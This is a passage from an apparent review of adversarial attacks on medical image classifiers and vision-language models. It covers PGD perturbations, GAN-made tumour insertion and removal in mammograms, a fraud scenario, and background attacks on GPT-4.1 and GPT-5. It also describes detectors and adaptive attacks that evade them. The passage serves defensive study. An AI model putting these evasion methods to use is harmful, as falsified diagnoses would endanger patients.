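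2. Score each attribute's utility and detectability. Ask doctors which of the suspicious attributes are legitimate evidence. If the scanner scores high on both and has no medical relevance, it goes to the top of the list.
3. Compute the AUROC within each hospital, and within each combination of hospital and view that has enough patients. If the figure falls to 0.70, most of the apparent skill came from comparing patients in different settings. If it stays near 0.88, the differences between hospitals explain little of it.
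4. Cover the lungs, then the borders, and test the finished model each time. High scores without the lungs call for a closer look at the heart, tubes, text and body position before anyone concludes that the model uses a shortcut.
5. Change the suspected cue directly. If the hospitals keep unprocessed files, run the same X-ray through each hospital's software and compare the model's scores. The patient is identical in both versions, so a consistent difference shows that the processing affects the prediction.
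6. If a cue remains unexplained, generate counterfactuals and have a panel interpret them. Treat each suggestion as a new suspect and return to step 5. Heatmaps can help choose a region to alter, but a normal-looking heatmap is no reason to stop.
7. If outsiders could have altered the training images, search the activations for unusual groups and the model for triggers. Add any candidate pattern to new X-rays from sick patients and count how many the model then calls healthy.
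8. Test the model at the hospital that plans to use it, on images its own radiologists have labelled. Check the threshold as well as the AUROC, and repeat the test whenever the hospital changes its scanners or software.

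## How easily can invisible changes mislead medical classifiers?

A classifier that passes such an audit can still give a wrong diagnosis if someone alters an image before the model receives it. Gradient-based perturbations work on medical images as they do on photographs, and in laboratory tests they have reduced diagnostic accuracy to zero. The danger to patients also depends on whether an attacker could access a hospital's images and on what they would gain by changing them.

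### What an attacker needs

An attacker has to alter the image somewhere between the scanner and the model. Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), and staff and software retrieve them from there. According to *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022), researchers have shown that intruders can hack into a PACS from the internet or walk in and attach a hidden device to its network. Some attackers would not need to break in, because doctors, insurers and companies that run drug trials already handle medical images.

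Knowing the model also helps an attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. They then computed PGD perturbations on the network under attack or, to test attacks without access to it, on a substitute, a separately trained network of the same design. The table shows the attacked network's accuracy.

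| Images | Unaltered | Perturbed using the network itself | Perturbed using a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The substitute worked well, but transfer was easier because it had the same design as the target. Finlayson and colleagues consider a shared design realistic because most successful medical classifiers adapt one of a few networks already trained on ImageNet. They describe the perturbations as imperceptible but don't report testing whether people could see them.

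### The fraud scenario and its critics

Finlayson and colleagues discuss money more than any other motive. Many American dermatologists earn a fee for each procedure, and an insurer might one day refuse to pay for surgery unless a classifier confirms that a mole is dangerous. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb photographs of harmless moles until the classifier classified them as melanoma. If the dermatologist chose borderline cases, on which specialists often disagree, an expert reviewing the photographs would have little reason to suspect fraud.

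Submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma would be simpler than altering the patient's own image, but an insurer could detect theswap by comparing each submission with earlier images of the same patient. Skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often distinctive enough to identify a person. A small perturbation would pass this check because it leaves the identifying details in place.

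Insurers and drug companies could have motives too. An insurer might perturb retinal images to hide disease from a classifier and avoid paying for eye surgery. A company testing a cancer drug might perturb scans so that a model measures tumours as smaller than they are.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) brought the argument to a wider audience in the journal *Science*. It presented upcoding, the existing practice of choosing the billing codes that bring the highest payment, as at least a precursor of such attacks. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson defends the comparison by pointing out that a 2004 paper on adversarial classification already discussed fraud detection alongside spam.

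"There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," Matthew Lungren, a radiology AI specialist at Stanford, said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). His objection is strong as long as insurers pay based on codes that a doctor enters, because entering a false code requires no knowledge of neural networks. It would be weaker if insurers' software started checking the images.

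The evidence on real attacks dates from 2019. Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* reports that the *Science* researchers said nobody had identified a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Neither statement can rule out an attack since then. A lack of reports would also be weak evidence that none has happened, because an image looks normal after a successful perturbation.

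### Do medical images need smaller perturbations?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for the same three diseases with L∞ budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy from 91% to 0% on retinal photographs, from 94% to 0% on chest X-rays and from 88% to 0.4% on skin photographs. On chest X-rays, even a budget of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.6%.

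However, the chest X-ray classifier was a weak target. Its AUROC on unaltered images was only 0.61, so its 94% accuracy may be mainly due to the large majority of X-rays that showed no disease. But PGD also defeated Finlayson and colleagues' classifier for the same task, which had an AUROC of 0.94.

Saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file would mostly erase or distort an attacker's smallest changes, such as a change of 0.3 brightness steps. Files with more brightness levels, such as 16-bit mammograms, could preserve them.

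Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than natural photographs, but their comparison does not establish this. They say that photographs often require perturbations larger than 8/255. That figure comes from targeted attacks on classifiers with many labels, whereas a classifier with two diagnoses has only one possible wrong answer. Untargeted attacks on photographs can succeed with perturbations as small as those that work on medical images. For example, perturbations of 1/255 reduced the accuracy of Redgrave and Czajka's bird classifier to 0.15%.

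Ma and colleagues offer two reasons why medical classifiers might be more fragile:

- Medical images can contain complex biological texture. The highlighted areas in saliency maps were larger for some medical images than for the photographs used for comparison, and they included areas unrelated to the disease.
- The networks may be too complex for the task. ResNet-50 was designed for large collections of natural photographs, but its activations for medical images showed only simple patterns. When the researchers moved images gradually in two adversarial directions, the loss rose steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around photographs.

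Ma and colleagues consider the second reason more important. But all their classifiers had the same design, so they did not test whether a smaller network would be harder to fool.

### Why the perturbations were easy to detect

The same perturbations changed the classifiers' activations in ways that were easy to detect. Detectors that used activations near the output distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 for every attack and image type. On natural photographs, comparable detectors often scored below 0.80 against some of these attacks.

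Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network responds. In a medical image, the activations are often concentrated in a small region, so new activity elsewhere stands out. The perturbations covered the whole image, and heatmaps showed the network's focus moving from the diseased area to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. In a photograph of a cat, the focus stayed on the cat, moving from its ear to its face.

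This suggests that an attacker might avoid detection by changing only the lesion. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed such an attack for skin and retinal images. They argue that perturbing the whole image makes an attack less well concealed, and they also limit damage to the image's texture. Confining the changes to the lesion would remove one of the clues that Ma and colleagues identified. However, the perturbation must still alter the network's activations to change the diagnosis, and a detector might recognise that alteration.

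High detection scores are also weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who knows about it. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) describes a method by Yao and colleagues that can be added to any attack to make its effect on the activations harder to detect.

### Adding and removing tumours in mammograms

A radiologist can still see what a perturbed image shows. If a model reports cancer in a breast that looks healthy, the contradiction may expose the attack. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, therefore tested changes meant to mislead both the model and the radiologist.

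The researchers used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer. They trained one network to diagnose cancer and two others to alter mammograms by inserting cancerous tissue into healthy images or removing it from images with cancer. The altering networks were part of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. This pushes the generator to make more convincing images.

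On real test images, the diagnostic model had an AUROC of 0.82. It correctly classified 44 of the 74 images with cancer and 319 of the 364 without. Zhou and colleagues then gave it altered versions of those 363 correctly classified images, and its classification changed for 251 of them (69.1%). Alterations meant to remove cancer changed the classification of 42 of 44 images, while those meant to insert it did so for 209 of 319.

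Some of these changed answers are errors in a different sense from those caused by a faint perturbation. If a generator erased every sign of a tumour, "no cancer" reasonably describes the altered image, although it is wrong about the patient. The generators may also have added faint patterns that influenced the model without looking like tissue. No radiologists diagnosed the altered images in the study, so its results cannot show which of these effects changed the model's answers.

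Five breast-imaging specialists judged whether images were real. They first looked at 100 images that they knew were real, then judged another 100 real images without being told they were real. In the main test, they judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then trained on 100 sets, each containing a real image, its altered version and a picture of the difference, with no further explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half altered. The table shows how often they recognised real and altered images before and after training.

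| Radiologist's experience | Altered, before | Altered, after | Real, before | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The five radiologists averaged 64% correct judgements both before and after the training, although Zhou and colleagues say it "showed promise". Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years caught more altered images but also rejected more real ones, which suggests that this radiologist had become more suspicious rather than better at telling them apart. The least experienced radiologist caught fewer altered images after training.

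Even the best result would be hard to use in a hospital, where altered images would presumably be rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is altered, and a radiologist recognises 70% of altered images and wrongly rejects 5% of unaltered ones. The radiologist would raise about 70 false alarms for every altered image caught.

The study tests realism as well as invisibility because a generative model changed the content of these images. The radiologists did not see the original and altered images side by side. They could miss an alteration because it was too faint to see or because they mistook it for normal tissue or a real tumour. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) considers attacks that use small perturbations more feasible, and therefore more likely, than attacks that add or remove signs of disease.

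### Attacks on vision-language models

Recent experiments have moved from classifiers with a fixed list of diagnoses to vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 100 perturbed chest X-rays, 25 each of normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, a general term for abnormal pale areas. The researchers had no access to the model's parameters, so they computed the perturbations on a public image encoder and relied on them also working on GPT-4.1.

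The case study reports a success rate of 61%, counting each misdiagnosis as a success, but it does not report how often GPT-4.1 was right about the unaltered X-rays. Random guessing among four diagnoses would be wrong 75% of the time, so a 61% error rate alone does not show how much the perturbations lowered the model's accuracy.

In one example, GPT-4.1 correctly diagnosed lung opacity in the original X-ray with high confidence. In the perturbed version, it diagnosed COVID-19, again with high confidence, and described findings that supported this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues note that the two conditions are already hard to tell apart. The example shows that a model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, but not how often it does.

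In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 medical images such as X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. Their attack changes only the background, unlike the attack confined to lesions, so the part a doctor needs stays intact. They computed the perturbations on public encoders.

Their main measure is a score from a language model, which gives high marks when an attack changes important diagnostic details but leaves the report plausible. The table shows the average scores for three of the models at different L∞ budgets.

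| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

A score of 0.48 does not mean 48% of the diagnoses were wrong. The main results also lack a score for unaltered images, so the models' ordinary mistakes may account for part of these figures. The strongest results used a budget of 16/255, twice the budget at which people in earlier experiments often noticed changes to photographs.

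For GPT-5, Ghosh and colleagues report a combined score of 0.408 for effectiveness and image similarity. They write that this nearly doubles the best competing attack's 0.225, but their table lists a competing attack at 0.33, which would make the improvement about 25%.

A separate test on 100 chest X-rays counted wrong classifications. The attack's success rate was above 90% for BioMedLlama-Vision, a model specialised in medicine. The paper also shows individual cases, including one in which a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal after the attack.

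Ghosh and colleagues claim that their images can deceive human experts. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the images higher in quality than those from two competing attacks. These ratings do not measure how often doctors can tell an altered image from an unaltered one.

### From a stored file to a hospital

Nearly all these results come from digital tests, in which researchers altered a stored image and gave it directly to a model. In a hospital, software may resize, compress or convert the image first, which can weaken a perturbation. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, processing meant to remove perturbations greatly reduced their effect but did not eliminate it. The judge's score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 for BioMedLlama-Vision.

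Image processing can also mislead a model when nobody intends an attack. Apostolidis and Papakostas embedded digital watermarks, which hospitals can use to verify that an image is authentic, in X-rays, CT scans and brain scans. In the worst case, the watermarks reduced the accuracy of classifiers that looked for COVID-19 in CT scans by almost 50%. The strongest watermarks were visible, and the published results use the most damaging position for each setting, so a typical watermark would probably do less harm. But even the weakest watermark reduced one classifier's accuracy on CT scans by 12.2%.

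Attackers can avoid altering files by changing what is in front of the camera. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could fix an adversarial patch to the lens of a retinal camera. In their digital tests, patches computed on a substitute network reduced accuracy to below 10% for all three diseases. Patches are visible, but they work on many images without the attacker having to alter each one. Standardised imaging would help the attacker because a patient's eye or chest is always in roughly the same position, while a self-driving car's camera captures road signs at many angles and in different light.

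Doctors provide another check that digital tests usually leave out. They can compare a scan with earlier ones and with the patient's notes, which Zhou and colleagues expect to expose a substituted image. This check offers less protection when software makes the diagnosis alone. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had approved the first image-analysis system that could diagnose disease without a clinician's input. The system diagnoses eye problems caused by diabetes.

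## How can one tell that an image has been altered?

A hospital could run a detector on each image before a classifier uses it to make a diagnosis. A detector is a program that gives each image a suspicion score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Its *detection rate* is the share of altered images it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of unaltered images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Most detectors compare the classifier's predictions before and after a mild change to the image, look for unusual activations in the classifier, or learn from examples of altered images.

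### Comparing predictions before and after a mild change

Many adversarial perturbations stop working if the image changes slightly. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses this as a test:

1. Run the classifier on the image x and record g(x), the list of probabilities it gives to the classes.
2. Make a simplified copy x′, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours.
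3. Run the classifier on the copy and add up the differences between the two lists: score = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁ = Σ |g_c(x) − g_c(x′)|, summed over every class c.
4. Repeat this with other simplifications, keep the largest score, and raise an alarm if it passes the threshold.

The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and smoothing the image changes them to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The score is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.85 + 0.82 + 0.03 = 1.70, which strongly suggests that the image was altered. For an unaltered image, the probabilities might move from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, for a score of 0.08.

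The simplification has to disrupt the perturbation while leaving ordinary images intact. On CIFAR-10, reducing each colour to 16 levels raised a classifier's average accuracy under eleven attacks from 2% to 45%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 93.1%. Light median smoothing raised accuracy under attack to 77% but lowered clean accuracy to 89.3%. Keeping the largest of several scores helps catch different kinds of attack, but it can also cause more false alarms, because a clean image is then scored by the simplification that damaged it most.

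A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks known at the time.

### Looking for unusual activations

An image that a network labels "deer" should produce activations similar to those of other deer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures the similarity at several layers of the network:

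1. From clean training images, compute the average activations μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how activations normally vary around these averages.
2. For a new image with activations h, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class, D_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), and keep the smallest.
3. Combine the results from all the layers, using weights learned from examples.

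The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in activations that normally vary little. If two independent activations each differ from the class average by 0.5, one with a variance of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while one with a variance of 0.01 adds 25. The published algorithm uses the distance to the closest class at each layer, but a detector can also use the distance to the predicted class, which tests whether the image is typical of the label the classifier gave it.

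Ma and colleagues found that detectors based on activations did especially well on medical images. However, each detector is specific to one network. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that replacing the network may change both the number of activations and their distribution, so a hospital that updates its classifier may also need a new detector.

### Training a detector on altered images

The third approach treats detection as another classification task. The developers perturb a set of images, label the perturbed copies z = 1 and the originals z = 0, and train a network to output the probability p(x) that image x is altered. Training lowers the average of

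−[z · log p(x) + (1 − z) · log(1 − p(x))].

With natural logarithms, an altered image adds 0.11 to this sum if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is only 0.1.

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared five such detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They first trained VGG16 networks, an older convolutional design, to recognise cancer. The networks were 75.4% accurate on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 92.4% on MRI. PGD perturbations of up to 0.004 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 1/255) reduced these figures to 25.6%, 23.9% and 7.7%.

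Two of the detectors were complete networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. The other three applied simpler statistical methods to activations from a DenseNet-121. The researchers trained all five on clean images and on images perturbed with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the gradient-sign step much as PGD does. They tested the detectors on BIM, PGD and the one-step gradient-sign attack. Half the test images were clean, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the detectors' accuracy against BIM.

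| Detector | CT, 0.004 | CT, 0.008 | Mammograms, 0.004 | Mammograms, 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 | MRI, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 100% | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% | 92.3% | 69.8% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 95.3% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9% | 91.4% | 68.7% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
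| Random forest | 81.2% | 89.1% | 61.7% | 75.9% | 70.9% | 97.9% |

A detector that works well against one kind of perturbation may do worse against another. Against PGD at 0.004, the ResNet-50 detector scored 100% on CT and mammograms and 90.0% on MRI. But it scored only 73.3% on MRI scans altered by the one-step attack, which is usually weaker.

The smallest changes were the hardest to detect because they alter the activations least. Training the detector on smaller changes helps until the differences between clean and altered images become too slight for it to learn.

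Joel and colleagues argue that the perturbations a detector misses also do less harm, but the MRI results make this less reassuring. At a perturbation size of 0.004, PGD caused the cancer classifier to misclassify more than 90% of the scans, while the DenseNet-121 detector was only 80.5% accurate at telling altered scans from clean ones.

The team also compared detection against adversarial training, using an equal mixture of clean images and images perturbed by BIM at 0.004. Discarding the images that the ResNet-50 detector flagged raised diagnostic accuracy from about 50% to 75.6% on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 74.1% on MRI. Adversarial training gave 75.8% on CT, 66.6% on mammograms and 87.9% on MRI. Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy only on CT, at 77.6%.

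### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the attacks in that comparison were designed to avoid the detectors. An ordinary PGD attack is optimized only to raise the classifier's loss, so any traces it leaves in the activations are a by-product. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a perturbation that changes the label and also keeps the suspicion score low. Detection rates on ordinary attacks are little evidence of how well a detector would work against such an attacker. To measure that, researchers have to run an *adaptive evaluation*, in which they attack the classifier and the detector together.

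Many published detectors have failed this kind of test. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, examined 14 detectors and found that the vast majority had not faced adaptive attacks before publication. Many of them failed completely in later evaluations. Some developers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr thinks these were probably too weak.

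A weak attack makes a detector look better than it is, just as it inflates robust accuracy. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) therefore recommend attacking each detector directly, checking that every perturbation stays within the budget, and reporting how often the attack fools the classifier. They did this on three collections of small images for four standard detectors, two that used the classifier's outputs and two that used its activations. With a budget of 8/255, 97% to 100% of the successful attacks escaped detection. On CIFAR-10, a simplified Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.006, which means it nearly always scored altered images as more normal than clean ones.

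The same paper proposes a detector trained against adaptive attacks. The detector is a second network, called a verifier, that starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, a program searches for images that mislead the classifier and are also difficult for the verifier, and the verifier learns to give them their original labels. An image's suspicion score is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer.

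With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the verifier missed 51% to 57% of adaptive attacks under the L∞ budget. Without the adaptive training, it missed 99.8% on CIFAR-10. That training used only L∞ perturbations, and the verifier missed an attack with an L2 budget about 95% of the time on two of the three datasets and 38% of the time on the third.

### Comparing an image with 70 descriptions

Two papers from October 2026 report high detection rates on ordinary attacks, but only one, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), includes an adaptive test. That paper uses a CLIP-type model to score how well each image matches 70 general descriptions in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.

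A perturbation that turns "ship" into "frog" may also disturb the image's match with descriptions that have nothing to do with either. The detector condenses the 70 scores into 43 numbers, which record:

- how strongly the image matches each category;
- whether similar descriptions receive similar scores;
- how far the scores depart from those of clean images;
- how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast.

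A small network trained on clean and altered images computes a suspicion score from these numbers. The method combines all three approaches to detection.

The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with three image encoders and five attacks. When it was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to more than 0.99. When it was trained only on PGD, its AUROC was still at least 0.90 on the other four attacks. In one setting, with PGD on CIFAR-10, it detected 92.9% of altered images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the perturbations were relatively large, at 0.04 per pixel value (about 10/255).

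A much simpler detector, which uses only the model's confidence in its answer, did better in 6 of the 15 comparisons on Tiny-ImageNet. But it was far less consistent, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.91 on STL-10.

The adaptive test covered three attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The detector's average AUROC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, compared with about 0.99 on both when the attacks were designed without regard to the detector. Four other detectors averaged 0.65 to 0.75 under the same kind of test.

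The paper does not give a detection rate for the adaptive attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the suspicion scores of clean and altered images were both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.79 would mean catching about 31% of altered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. This is better than guessing, but an attacker who knows how the detector works would probably get past it most of the time.

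### Adding noise to medical scans

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, use random noise to test whether a medical image has been attacked. Their program adds noise with a standard deviation of a few percent of the brightness range and measures how much the model's output changes. It repeats this eight times and takes the median. An alarm follows if the change exceeds

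θ = 2 × std(t),

where t is the set of changes that noise causes in clean images.

They tested the method on children's chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans, using three networks and four attacks. Each network classified images as healthy or diseased. On average, the method detected 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The detection rate ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, depending on the network, image type and attack.

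Several choices in the experiment favour the detector. The researchers discarded attacks that failed to change the diagnosis and images that the network had misdiagnosed before they were altered. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, but it raises the share of altered images that the method detects. In a test on the whole chest X-ray set with one network, the method detected 86.1% of altered images. The best noise level also varied between 0.02 and 0.05 across networks and image types, and was 0.01 for one of the attacks, but a hospital would not know which attack to set it for.

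The attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, so many of the altered images probably lay just beyond the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the diagnosis back.

The paper's conclusion cites "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as one of the method's strengths, but the paper reports no attempt to make one. The researchers argue that noise destroys the perturbation, so an attacker would need one that survives noise, which they consider difficult to create.

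Random noise does not necessarily cancel a perturbation, even when the noise is stronger. In the earlier linear classifier with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 typically shifts the score by about 0.12. A matched perturbation of only 1/255 shifts it by 5.9, so the noise would almost never undo it. Real networks are not linear, however, and noise did undo many of the perturbations in this experiment.

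In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, most ordinary PGD perturbations survived small random changes to the image. The detector based on 70 descriptions also relies partly on stability under mild changes, and adaptive attacks weakened it considerably. The claim that no adaptive attack is possible is therefore unsupported, and the 94.8% applies only to attackers who don't know about the noise test.

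### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

There is a limit to how much easier it is to detect an altered image than to classify it correctly, even though a detector does not have to work out what the image originally showed. Tramèr proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

His proof treats the classifier and the detector as one system, which either gives an image a label or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε on an image x with label y if it meets two conditions:

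- it gives the unaltered image x the label y;
- it either rejects every image within distance ε of x or gives it the label y.

Now suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and use that image's label.

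The search always succeeds, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system does not reject it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but x and x′ are both within ε/2 of x̂, so they are at most ε apart. Within ε of x, the system gives no label except y, so the new classifier's answer is correct.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender transmits each digit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three errors to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the valid message closer to what arrived.

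The new classifier may be impossible to run in practice, because an image can be altered in an enormous number of ways even when only small changes are allowed, and no known method searches them all efficiently. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. An extraordinary result for a detector should therefore be as surprising as the equivalent result for a classifier.

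He used the theorem to check the 14 published detectors. From each detector's reported error rates, he calculated a lower limit on the share of images that it handled correctly under attack:

1 − (false-alarm rate + share of altered images missed + error rate on clean images).

For 12 of the 14 detectors, this implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The Mahalanobis results in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, when the best classifier achieved 59%. The results in *Feature Squeezing* implied at least 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5, when the best classifier achieved 54%.

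The developers had not necessarily claimed that their detectors would withstand every attack within the budget. Many had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. The comparison shows that the results are unlikely to hold in that case, but they may still be accurate for the attacks tested.

Results from methods with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. One guaranteed classifier achieved 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a guaranteed detector achieved 37% at 8/255. The converse also holds: a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though this detector may also be impractical to run. Letting a system reject images can therefore double the size of the change it withstands, but it does not remove the underlying difficulty. The theorem applies only where the size of a change behaves like a distance, so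 it does not cover adversarial patches as researchers usually measure them.

### When almost every alarm is false

A detector faces the same problem as the radiologists who looked for altered mammograms: if alterations are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is altered, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million images:

- 100 are altered, and the detector flags 95 of them;
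- 999,900 are unaltered, and it flags 9,999 of them.

Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 alarms are real. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each would need about 336 hours to find the 95 altered images. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The share of altered images in this example is invented because nobody knows the true figure for hospitals.

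Laboratory tests can understate how many alarms would be false when altered images are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a test with equal numbers of clean and altered images and a threshold that flags 2% of clean images. In that test, about 98% of the alarms from a detector that catches 95% of altered images would be real. If only 1 image in 10,000 were altered, about 0.5% of its alarms would be real. At that same rate of alteration, the noise test for medical scans, which on average detects 94.8% of altered images and flags 3.0% of clean ones, would raise about 316 false alarms for every real one.

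Small test sets also cannot show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. The chest X-ray test set in the noise study has 624 images. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on that many clean images, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%, about 50 times the rate needed in this example.

### Signing scans

Cryptographic signing lets software detect that an image has been altered without judging its appearance. When a hospital scanner saves an image, it computes a hash, a short string of digits that would almost certainly change if even one pixel did. The scanner then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which it stores with the image. Before making a diagnosis, the hospital's software recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. Without the secret key, an attacker cannot produce a valid signature for an altered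 image.

The check works equally well for large and small perturbations, and knowing how it works does not help an attacker. If every image in the earlier example had been signed before the 100 alterations, the check would detect all 100 and raise no false alarms, provided the other files stayed exactly the same. Unlike the watermarks that Apostolidis and Papakostas tested, a signature stored alongside the image leaves the pixels unchanged, so it cannot affect the classifier.

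Resizing an image or compressing it with any loss of detail invalidates the signature, even when the processing is legitimate. The software therefore has to check the original file before processing it, or sign each new version. Hospitals also need to protect the secret keys and decide what to do with unsigned images from older equipment.

A valid signature shows only that the image has not changed since signing. It does not detect a patch on the camera lens or tampering by an attacker who controls the scanner, because the alteration is already there when the device signs the file. It also does not reveal whether someone has attached a false label to a training image, unless the signature covers the label too.

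The same limit applies to hidden cues that nobody planted. The faint trace left by a particular scanner's processing, or the marker that shows the patient's left side, is part of the image from the start. A classifier that uses either as a shortcut can make the same mistake on a correctly signed scan.
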